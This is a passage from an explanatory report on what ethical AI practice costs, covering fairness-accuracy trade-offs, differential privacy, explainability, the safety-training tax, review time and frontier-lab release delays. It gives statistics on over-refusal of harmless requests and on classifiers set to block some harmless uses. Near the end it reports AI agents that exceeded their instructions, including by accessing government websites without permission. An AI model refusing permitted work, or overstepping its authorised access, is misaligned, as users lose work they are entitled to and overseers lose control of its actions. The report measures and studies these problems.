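All of these experiments add a fairness rule to a model without giving it new information. US property taxes show what can happen when the information improves. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. Many assessors have little data on each home, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $140,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.4% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%, which economists call a regressive tax.

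*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 million home sales in 95% of US counties between 2018 and 2023. By one standard measure, property tax assessments were regressive in 98% of counties, meaning that cheaper homes were assessed at a higher share of their value than expensive ones. The researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three facts about each property, such as its size and the year it was built, and the other used up to 12 more. Adding the extra facts changed both accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

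A simple three-fact model is easy to outperform, so they also tried to improve on the assessments that counties actually use. They added public Census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education levels, to models based on those assessments. Both measures changed significantly in only 238 of 1,619 counties (about 15%). Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved while the other got worse.

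Accuracy and fairness go together here because extra data spreads the estimates out, pulling cheap homes down and expensive ones up. Smith and colleagues give a formula for this. If models A and B have the same average error, and prices are in logarithms, the gain in fairness from switching to B is proportional to

½[(Var_B − Var_A) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)]

where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE is its mean squared error. A model with smaller errors and more varied predictions must be fairer. A model with smaller errors but *less* varied predictions might not be.

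Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Most successful appeals correct a real overestimate, so average accuracy improves. But if rich owners get their overestimates corrected and poor owners don't, the tax becomes more regressive.

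These results don't refute the theoretical case. The researchers gave the models new data, which changes what the best model can do, and they didn't impose a fairness rule. They also defined fairness in a way that a perfect model satisfies. Most assessors could also improve a lot, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical models to value homes. An office that already has excellent data and models might well face a trade-off.

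Which data a team collects also matters. Fallah and colleagues show mathematically that when one model serves two groups and data is limited, the errors can fall mostly on one group. One group's predictions can get worse and the other's better while overall performance barely changes. They recommend collecting similar amounts of data from each group if the groups are very different and the team knows little about them in advance. Their proofs mostly concern simple linear models, but Facebook's Portal camera had a similar problem.

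### A poor starting model exaggerates the cost

Some teams can make their model fairer just by tuning it well. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ordinary training with more than a dozen alternatives on seven image datasets, covering faces, skin disease and birds. They used over 10,000 hours of GPU time, partly to tune each method separately for each dataset. Many of the specialised fairness methods did no better overall than a well-tuned ordinary model. Where earlier studies compared a new fairness method with a badly tuned model, the gains they reported may therefore have been achievable through tuning alone.

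The most reliable improvement came from RandAugment, a technique that wasn't designed for fairness. It makes randomly altered copies of the training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets and performance for the worst-off group on six, with essentially no change for that group on the seventh. Tan and colleagues present this as evidence that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

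That conclusion depends on what "fairer" means. In their own figures, the gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven datasets, because the better-off group improved more than the worse-off group. A hospital would probably still prefer the new skin disease model because it is at least as good for every group, but a regulator who looks only at the gap might not.

Methods that penalise a model for treating groups differently made it fairer but less accurate. On a dataset of celebrity faces, one such method raised the equalized odds score from 82 to 94 and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. Another raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 and lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

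Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared several fairness methods with their estimate of the best possible result. Most of the methods fell short of it, many of them even without a fairness requirement. If a method loses five points of accuracy and the theoretical minimum is two, the other three come from the method. On one real dataset, though, the researchers had to get the underlying probabilities from another model, so their estimate depends on how good that model was.

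### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

All of these accuracy figures measure how often a model agrees with the labels in a dataset, and the labels may be wrong. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of them in need, and caseworkers recorded all 50 in group A but only 30 in group B. A model that copied the caseworkers exactly would score 100% on their labels, though it would miss 20 people in need. A model that classified everyone correctly would score only 90% on those labels, even though it is fairer and its true accuracy is ten points higher.

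*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) makes this objection to much of the field. Researchers rarely have the true labels, and many ignore the problem or call it out of scope. If the labels contain past unfairness, the paper argues, the supposed trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, "which is tautological".

Some direct evidence supports the objection. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and less biased labels for the same pupils. The researchers trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. The methods showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on biased labels, but on the less biased labels, more fairness meant more accuracy. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, so a team that compares methods the standard way, on biased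 labels, could choose the wrong one. This is only one dataset, and few others have both sets of labels.

The harm from bad labels depends on how many there are. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests this by changing positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group. On COMPAS, a logistic regression model's balanced accuracy was 0.67 with no labels flipped, 0.68 with 20% flipped, 0.58 with 80% and 0.55 with 100%. On a different dataset about crime, flipping all of them lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.81.

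The right fix also depends on what is wrong with the data. *How to be fair?* (2024) separates label bias, where the recorded answers are wrong, from selection bias, where the dataset has the wrong mix of people. Reweighting the data helped with selection bias but not with label bias. Amsterdam relied on reweighting for Smart Check, so if caseworkers had been harsher on some groups, that bias would have stayed in the labels. This could be one reason the model looked fair in testing but was biased in the pilot, though nobody has shown this.

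The best reply to the objection is that unequal outcomes in the data are sometimes real. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) shows that fairness and accuracy agree in an imagined world where characteristics such as race and gender have no effect on the outcome. To justify that world as the standard, the paper assumes that differences between groups' base rates come entirely from past discrimination and from bias in how people collected the data. If a lender's records wrongly say that someone defaulted, correcting the label makes the model more accurate about the real world. But if discrimination left someone poorer and they really did default, the label is true. A model that predicts they would have repaid in a fairer world may help in deciding what policy would be just, but the lender will still lose money on the loan.

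Leininger and colleagues also tested their approach on real mortgage data, which they adjusted to resemble the fairer world. After the adjustment, making a model fairer no longer made it less accurate. But the test can't confirm that the differences they removed were all due to bias, because nobody can observe the fairer world.

A team therefore needs evidence that its labels are wrong before it uses the objection to dismiss a loss of accuracy. Another caseworker might dispute the judgement that a case is "investigation worthy", but a sale price is much harder to dispute. For labels that record judgements, a team could ask several people to review the same sample of cases without knowing which group the person in each case belongs to. If the fairer model does better on the new labels, at least some of the apparent loss came from errors in the old ones. Otherwise, the team has to decide whether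 the fairness gain is worth the loss.

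## What do privacy, explainability and safety training take from a model's performance?

Strict privacy protection usually reduces a model's performance a lot. Explainability reduces it little or not at all on data in tables, but much more on images and text. Safety training can badly damage a model's reasoning if developers do it crudely. As with fairness, the size of the loss depends heavily on the method and the starting model.

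### How private training works

Language models can memorise personal details in their training data and repeat them later. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

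ε (epsilon) is the "privacy budget", and a lower value means stricter privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose only one training record mentions a patient's diagnosis, and a model trained without that record would guess the diagnosis correctly 1% of the time. A model trained on the record can be right at most about e^ε times as often. With ε = 2, that limit is about 7.4%, because e² is about 7.4. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the limit is above 100% and rules out nothing in this example. Many studies still use values this high because stricter ones reduce accuracy further.

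The standard method of private training is called DP-SGD. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a version of it that repeats these steps:

1. Pick a batch of training examples at random.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example.
3. Clip the gradient, meaning shrink it if it is longer than a fixed limit, so that no single example has much influence.
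4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise.
5. Adjust the model using the noisy average.

The noise that hides whether any particular example was in the data also hides some of what the model should learn. Accuracy tends to fall most for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the model was 97% accurate on 8s and 99% on 2s. With private training (ε of about 6), it was 77% accurate on 8s and 98% on 2s.

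Clipping and noise both contributed to the loss of accuracy on 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. With a limit of 1, clipping cuts a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its length, but a gradient of 3 only to a third. Each batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily outweigh their gradients. Clipping without noise left the model 93% accurate on 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

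A company could easily miss this, because a 20-point loss for a group that makes up 1% of users lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Careful tuning doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tried at least 150 combinations of training settings per dataset and found that tuning sometimes gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but often left some groups worse off. Tuning on private data also leaks a little more information about it. Equal group sizes might not be enough either, since *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives two other sources of unequal losses: clipping itself and differences between the groups' features.

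### What private training costs

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that it trained privately from the start, with ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
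|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62% | 69% | 62% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe than Gemma 3. In exchange for the lost usefulness, Google couldn't detect any memorisation. Given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50, while every ordinary Gemma model did for some passages.

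The large loss on general knowledge results partly from what differential privacy is designed to do. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one training passage, the model essentially doesn't know it. The model may also make something up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2 2B, which used the same training data as VaultGemma but is twice as large, also scored about 50%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

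Private training also takes a lot of computing, because large batches are needed to average out the noise. Each VaultGemma batch held about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, and Google ran 100,000 rounds, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the dataset. McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing. Extra computing sometimes hardly helps unless the developer also adds data or relaxes the privacy budget.

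Few companies train a language model from scratch. A hospital would more likely fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further on its own records. Doing this privately can also lower performance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning with ε = 8 lowered the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, from 90% to 77% for sorting news by topic and from 80% to 48% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would give about 33%. Strengthening the privacy guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered each score by only another two points, so most of the loss came from using private training at all.

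Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, measured how much performance private training lost and how much protection it gave. Their models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.30 with differentially private training at ε = 6. They also tried to work out which notes had been in the training data. They scored 0.565 against the ordinary model, but did no better than guessing (0.5) against the private models. Private training therefore cut the F1 score by two-fifths to close a small leak. But differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a cleverer attack might have extracted more from the ordinary model.

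### Ways to lose less

The most effective way to limit the performance lost to privacy seems to be starting from a model already trained on public data. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) covers models that read chest X-rays. On one dataset, a model trained from scratch scored 76.5 without privacy and 51.8 with very strict privacy (ε of at most 1). Private training that started from a model already trained on similar images scored 83.5. Ordinary training would presumably also have scored higher from that start, so privacy still lowers performance, but a hospital gets a much more useful model.

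Larger starting models help as well. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned three sizes of RoBERTa, an older language model, with ε = 5. On the same sentence-comparison task as in the Llama tests, the smallest reached 57.5% and the largest 77.7%. The advice to train smaller private models is for models trained from scratch, which have to learn everything through the noise. Sha and colleagues also found that adjusting only carefully chosen layers raised average accuracy by up to about two points. However, private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data the starting model learned from.

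Other remedies take more time. Dufour and Duncan raised their F1 score from 0.30 to 0.33 by having larger private models write and label artificial notes, then training a smaller model on them. Training took 38–49 hours, compared with 5–10 for direct private training and 3 without privacy.

A remedy can also look better than it is if the test is too easy. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a study of a medical chatbot, reports that private training caused no significant loss on two measures of similarity to reference answers. But when the correct answer was "yes", "no" or "maybe", the privately trained models tended to give the most common answer.

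### Do explainable models predict worse?

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a common belief that complex models always predict better than ones people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of this belief, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for building understandable models from the start instead of building a black box and then trying to explain it. Explaining a finished black box does not reduce its accuracy, because its predictions stay the same, but the explanation is an approximation and may be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

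Rudin also argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age and income. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, calls it "unclear" whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

One popular kind of explainable model is the generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each column:

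g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

E[Y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed transformation (for example, one that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1), and each f is a curve that anyone can plot, so a doctor can see exactly how the predicted risk rises with blood pressure. But separate curves for age and a drug can't show that the drug is dangerous only for people over 70, unless the developer adds a term for the combination. A complex model can find such combinations by itself, so how much accuracy the simpler model loses depends on how much they affect the outcome.

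Explainability reduced performance very little in recent tests on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ways of predicting heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine, which fits curves using many small decision trees, scored 0.8430, while the best black box scored 0.8440. The black box took about 19 minutes to process 88,413 people, and the explainable model took a tenth of a second.

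*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested more widely, on 55 datasets. Its explainable method averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for the best version of the black box it was based on, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The method shows how much weight each past case has in a prediction. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so the method is less transparent than a set of curves.

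Explainable models are still slightly less accurate than black-box ones on some tabular datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an explainable neural network that matched XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three others. The network also beat older explainable models on nearly all of the datasets, so a team that tries only an old method may see a loss of accuracy that a newer one would avoid.

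Finding the right explainable model takes some work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 explainable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting numbers, such as prices. No method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into two categories, so a team would have to try several. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

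None of this helps much with images, sound or text. Unlike a column called "age", a single pixel means nothing by itself, because the meaning of an image depends on how thousands of pixels combine. Nobody has yet built a model that people can read like a set of curves and that writes or programs as well as a large language model.

### Does safety training make models less capable?

The alignment tax is any loss of capability caused by training a model to be safe and to follow its developers' intentions. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper gave an early measurement. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers, and the resulting model was more helpful but did worse on some tests of translation and reading comprehension. Mixing some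 of GPT-3's original training text into the new training reduced these losses.

Later researchers found similar losses and other remedies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports one comparison that favoured model merging, which blends the parameters of models from different stages of training. Merging still left a slight loss in performance.

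Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought the question back. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version the model refused after a short, fixed thought. In the other it reasoned at length first. They then tested it on mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 new harmful questions:

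| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32% | 1% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56% | 31% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its performance by more than reasoning training had raised it, probably because the model learned to stop thinking early as well as to refuse harmful questions. Training on reasoned refusals lowered performance less but left the model much less safe than short refusals did. The seven-point loss from reasoned refusals is rather uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from three problems on a 30-question mathematics competition.

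In two other reasoning models, a larger loss in reasoning didn't come with a larger gain in safety. After training on reasoned refusals, one model lost one point on a science test, and its share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The other lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The experiment used a deliberately simple process, with a separate stage of safety training at the end. Commercial developers can mix safety examples with reasoning problems, so these numbers don't measure how much capability their products lose. Researchers are also trying to make the separate stage less damaging. One method, reviewed in *Distribution-Grounded Refinement*, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead teaches the model to reason about safety, picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewards answers that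 a program can check. It defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's own reasoning score after safety training, so a lower score than a competitor's doesn't necessarily mean that safety training weakened the model's reasoning.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because they resemble harmful ones. It differs from lost capability because the model may still be able to answer. The two are easy to confuse because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer on a capability test.

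Developers publish refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, says that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.13% for the older Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of Opus 4.5's mistaken refusals were on sensitive subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity, so a chemistry teacher would see a rate higher than 0.23%.

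Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests, while Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 98.76% for Opus 4.1. If the tests are comparable, the newer model gave about ten fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and about one more needless refusal per 1,000 harmless requests. Harmless requests presumably far outnumber harmful ones in real use, so the extra refusals could still outnumber the harmful answers avoided.

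Newer models don't all refuse fewer harmless requests than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in tests with the company's coding tool, it found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

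Separate programs called classifiers can also check requests and block some of them, whatever the model would have said, so a low refusal rate for the model alone can understate how often users are turned away. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless uses because the model is better at hacking than earlier ones. They still made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did when that model launched.

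### Which losses could better methods remove?

Some of the accuracy lost to differential privacy is unavoidable. If a model must behave almost the same with or without a record, it can't reliably learn a fact that appears only in that record. But the mathematics allows more learning than current methods achieve. In the diagnosis example with ε = 2, one record can raise the chance of a correct answer from 1% to about 7%. Two records could raise it to about 55%, because the limits multiply, and with three the formula sets no limit below 100%. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε = 13, the formula would allow the model to learn a fact from a single record, but the model failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Clipping and noise cause most of that loss, so better methods could reduce it.

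Requiring a model to be explainable, like imposing a fairness rule, can't raise the best achievable accuracy, but it doesn't have to lower it. On tabular data, newer methods have reduced the accuracy lost until it is often too small to detect. On images and text the loss is still large, and nobody knows how much of it is unavoidable.

The loss of reasoning ability in safety training comes from the training method and could in principle fall to zero, since a model can refuse to help with a bomb without getting worse at algebra. Over-refusal probably can't be eliminated, because a nurse and a poisoner might ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words, and a model with no other information about them has to treat them alike. Asking users to prove who they are would help, but they would lose some privacy.

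## How much time does ethical work add?

Ethical work can take a few hours of form-filling or, when a project goes badly, a year of extra development. When practitioners discuss time, they mostly report not having enough of it. Fewer than two-thirds of the people Morley and colleagues surveyed felt they had enough time to think through the ethics of their products.

### Where the time goes

A team may spend time finding or relabelling data, choosing a fairness measure, testing, writing documentation, waiting for a review, and redoing work afterwards. Computing time is the easiest to measure, and Dufour and Duncan reported it for their private models. Figures for staff time are much harder to find.

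Practitioners complain about the demands of ethical data work but don't quantify them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly ethics staff from large technology companies. One interviewee wondered whether teams would have the money to collect a new dataset or relabel an old one, but didn't estimate how much either would take.

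Choosing a fairness measure can delay a team when nobody knows what score is good enough. When one interviewee recommended fairness software, engineers asked him whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. Teams also seem to plan this work badly. Deng and colleagues describe several workshop studies in which product managers and user researchers said they often underestimated the resources fairness testing needs.

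Testing takes longer when it depends on outside experts. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which companies wanted specialists to help evaluate a model but couldn't involve them because schedules didn't match and the budget was too small. Reported testing periods for frontier models, the most capable ones, range from days to six months.

The closest thing to a figure for time spent on documentation comes from Meta. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that experts "often spent hours" gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. If 20,000 reviews each needed three hours of preparation, the total would be 60,000 hours, or about 35 people working full time for a year. Protti is Meta's chief privacy officer for products and was promoting a faster replacement, so he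 had a reason to make the old process sound slow.

Many teams save time by not writing the documentation. A model card is a short document describing how developers trained a model and what it is for. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) calls writing one by hand time-consuming and reports that most existing models have an incomplete card or none. But missing documentation takes up time later. Deng and colleagues mention a field study in which coworkers struggled to interpret a team's results because the team had kept poor records of how it chose its data features and measures.

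The staff hours spent on a review can differ from the time it adds to a release. A two-hour review with a two-week queue delays the release by two weeks if everything else is finished, but adds no delay if the engineers still have two weeks of bugs to fix. Recording only staff hours would miss the delay in the first case, while counting all queue time as delay would overstate it in the second.

Rework can take the most time. After Amsterdam's Smart Check failed its pilot, staff who wanted to continue estimated that they needed about 12 more months, but the city never tested that estimate. The city's outside review was small by comparison. Deloitte charged €35,000 for it, about 7% of the estimated total spending. Often the rework never happens. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

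### Reviews just before launch

Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted ethics staff only at the end of development, for example after training a model but before releasing it. Problems then had to be corrected in a rush before the deadline, if they could be corrected at all. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of the same research, adds that ethics staff sometimes had only enough support or authority to get "a few of the necessary fixes" made. Sometimes they asked to delay a launch and the manager in charge refused.

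Managers had strong reasons to refuse, because company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations and employees' promotions depended on meeting deadlines and improving performance figures. One former ethics worker said that teams were friendly but would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." In such cases, the product launches on schedule but with known problems.

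Some managers may not ask for help earlier because they have never heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company, though a sample this small proves very little.

These accounts come mostly from people who focus on ethics. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without that focus, and many of the people the researchers approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. One director who took part said he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems didn't arise near a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticized his company in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

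### Is an early fix cheaper?

Several interviewees thought that ethics review would cause less trouble if it came earlier. One said that most of the anger about delays "could be taken away through a very early engagement". Similarly, software engineers often say that bugs cost more to fix the later a team finds them.

Fixing a problem with training data may take less time if the team catches it early. Suppose a speech recognition system works badly for older people because few of them are in its recordings. If a reviewer notices while the team is planning the recordings, the team can book more older speakers, which might take three extra days. If the reviewer notices after training, the team may need ten days for a second round of recordings, five to retrain the model, five to repeat the tests and one to update the documentation. The late fix would take 21 days, 18 more than the early one.

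However, a company has to pay for early reviews of every project, including those with no problem. Early review saves time on average if

p × c × (L − E) > r

where p is the share of projects with a problem, c is the chance that an early review catches it, L and E are the days needed for a late and an early fix, and r is the length of the review in days. In the example, L − E is 18. A one-day review that catches every problem saves time if more than about 6% of projects have one. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is about 11%.

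Ali and colleagues didn't record how long early or late fixes took, so their interviews don't show how large these numbers are in practice. Ethics staff worked more closely with teams that cared about ethics, and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. Early reviews may therefore have gone well partly because the most cooperative teams asked for them. A fair test would compare the days spent on similar problems found at different stages.

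Some late fixes take little work, such as the separate cut-offs that Rodolfa and colleagues applied to already trained models. Other problems are hard to find early. Smart Check's new biases appeared only in the pilot, and reviewers could hardly have predicted them at the design stage. Early review seems most useful for problems visible in a plan, such as a group missing from the data, so teams still need to test the finished model.

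The available software also makes it harder to do ethical work early in a project. Deng and colleagues found that fairness tools mostly check a model's predictions, which don't exist until the team has trained a model. Few tools help with exploring or labelling data. Even so, in studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams looked for bias in their training data while still defining the problem.

### Making review routine

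One proposal is to make ethics review as routine as code review, in which another engineer reads each change to a program before it goes into the product. Code review can also delay a change, but engineers expect it and can plan for it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by Ali and her colleagues, suggests that requiring ethics work early in a project could help.

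A few interviewees already worked this way. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of each project, and a committee reviewed only the "sensitive uses". This limits the extra time for low-risk products, and the interviewees usually liked the arrangement. *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that in companies with established procedures, review was "just another thing that teams have to go through" before a release. Teams expected it, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. That makes the time easier to plan for, though neither study measured whether the work takes less time overall.

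Ethics review is harder to make routine than code review. A code reviewer usually reads a small change and can block it, while ethics staff often can't block anything and have to judge how a product will affect people who may never have used anything like it. Routine can also make the work shallow. Stanford HAI warns that a product team might tick off the steps it is willing to take and ignore those that need thought. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that a checklist alone wouldn't necessarily change a product, but said it could bring the product to an expert's attention.

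### Can AI shorten the work?

For years, Meta's teams couldn't send product updates to billions of users until risk assessors approved them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025) described internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the new process also covers AI governance, and that any issues the automated review flags go to a person.

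An instant decision removes the wait for a reviewer. AI also fills in some of the forms. Protti writes that this saves time, but he gives no figure.

Some of the time saved may come from less careful reviews. A former Meta executive told NPR that "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny" creates higher risks. NPR also reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.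 To know whether AI had made reviews more efficient, Meta would need to compare how many problems the old and new systems miss, as well as how long they take.

There is even less direct evidence of how much time documentation adds outside Meta. *Unlocking Model Insights* offers a set of questions and answers for training AI systems to write model cards from research papers. Its stated aim is to save time, but that doesn't show how many hours such a system would save.

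AI tools now write most of the code at leading laboratories, but faster coding doesn't necessarily make testing faster, and it could make ethical work look more burdensome. If a product needs eight weeks of coding and two weeks of testing and review, the checks take up 20% of the schedule. If AI cuts the coding to two weeks and the checks still take two, they take up half the schedule. Managers might then press harder for shorter checks.

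### Safety testing at frontier laboratories

Competition can also shorten safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the newer o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

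The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* described less thorough tests with fewer resources. More people or automated tests working at the same time could have made up for the shorter testing period, but they said this hadn't happened. They were a small, anonymous group, but they had seen the testing themselves.

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed models for safety reasons. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI didn't say how long the delay would last. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions,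 in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

Some of that delay may come from ordinary quality control, since a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't want it to break into other computer systems in the process.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back its latest model on 30 November to give researchers six more weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) also reports the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

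The six-week figure is less precise than it seems, because Amodei described two delays and the passages CyberScoop quotes don't give a length for either. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The second delay could slow the company's own research even if customers never noticed it. Amodei called both kinds of delay "costly" but didn't quantify either.

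## Does it lose customers and revenue?

Some AI companies do lose business through ethical practice, mostly business they turn down themselves. There is much less evidence of customers leaving because a product became fairer or safer. Revenue figures are rare in both cases.

### How often start-ups turn customers away

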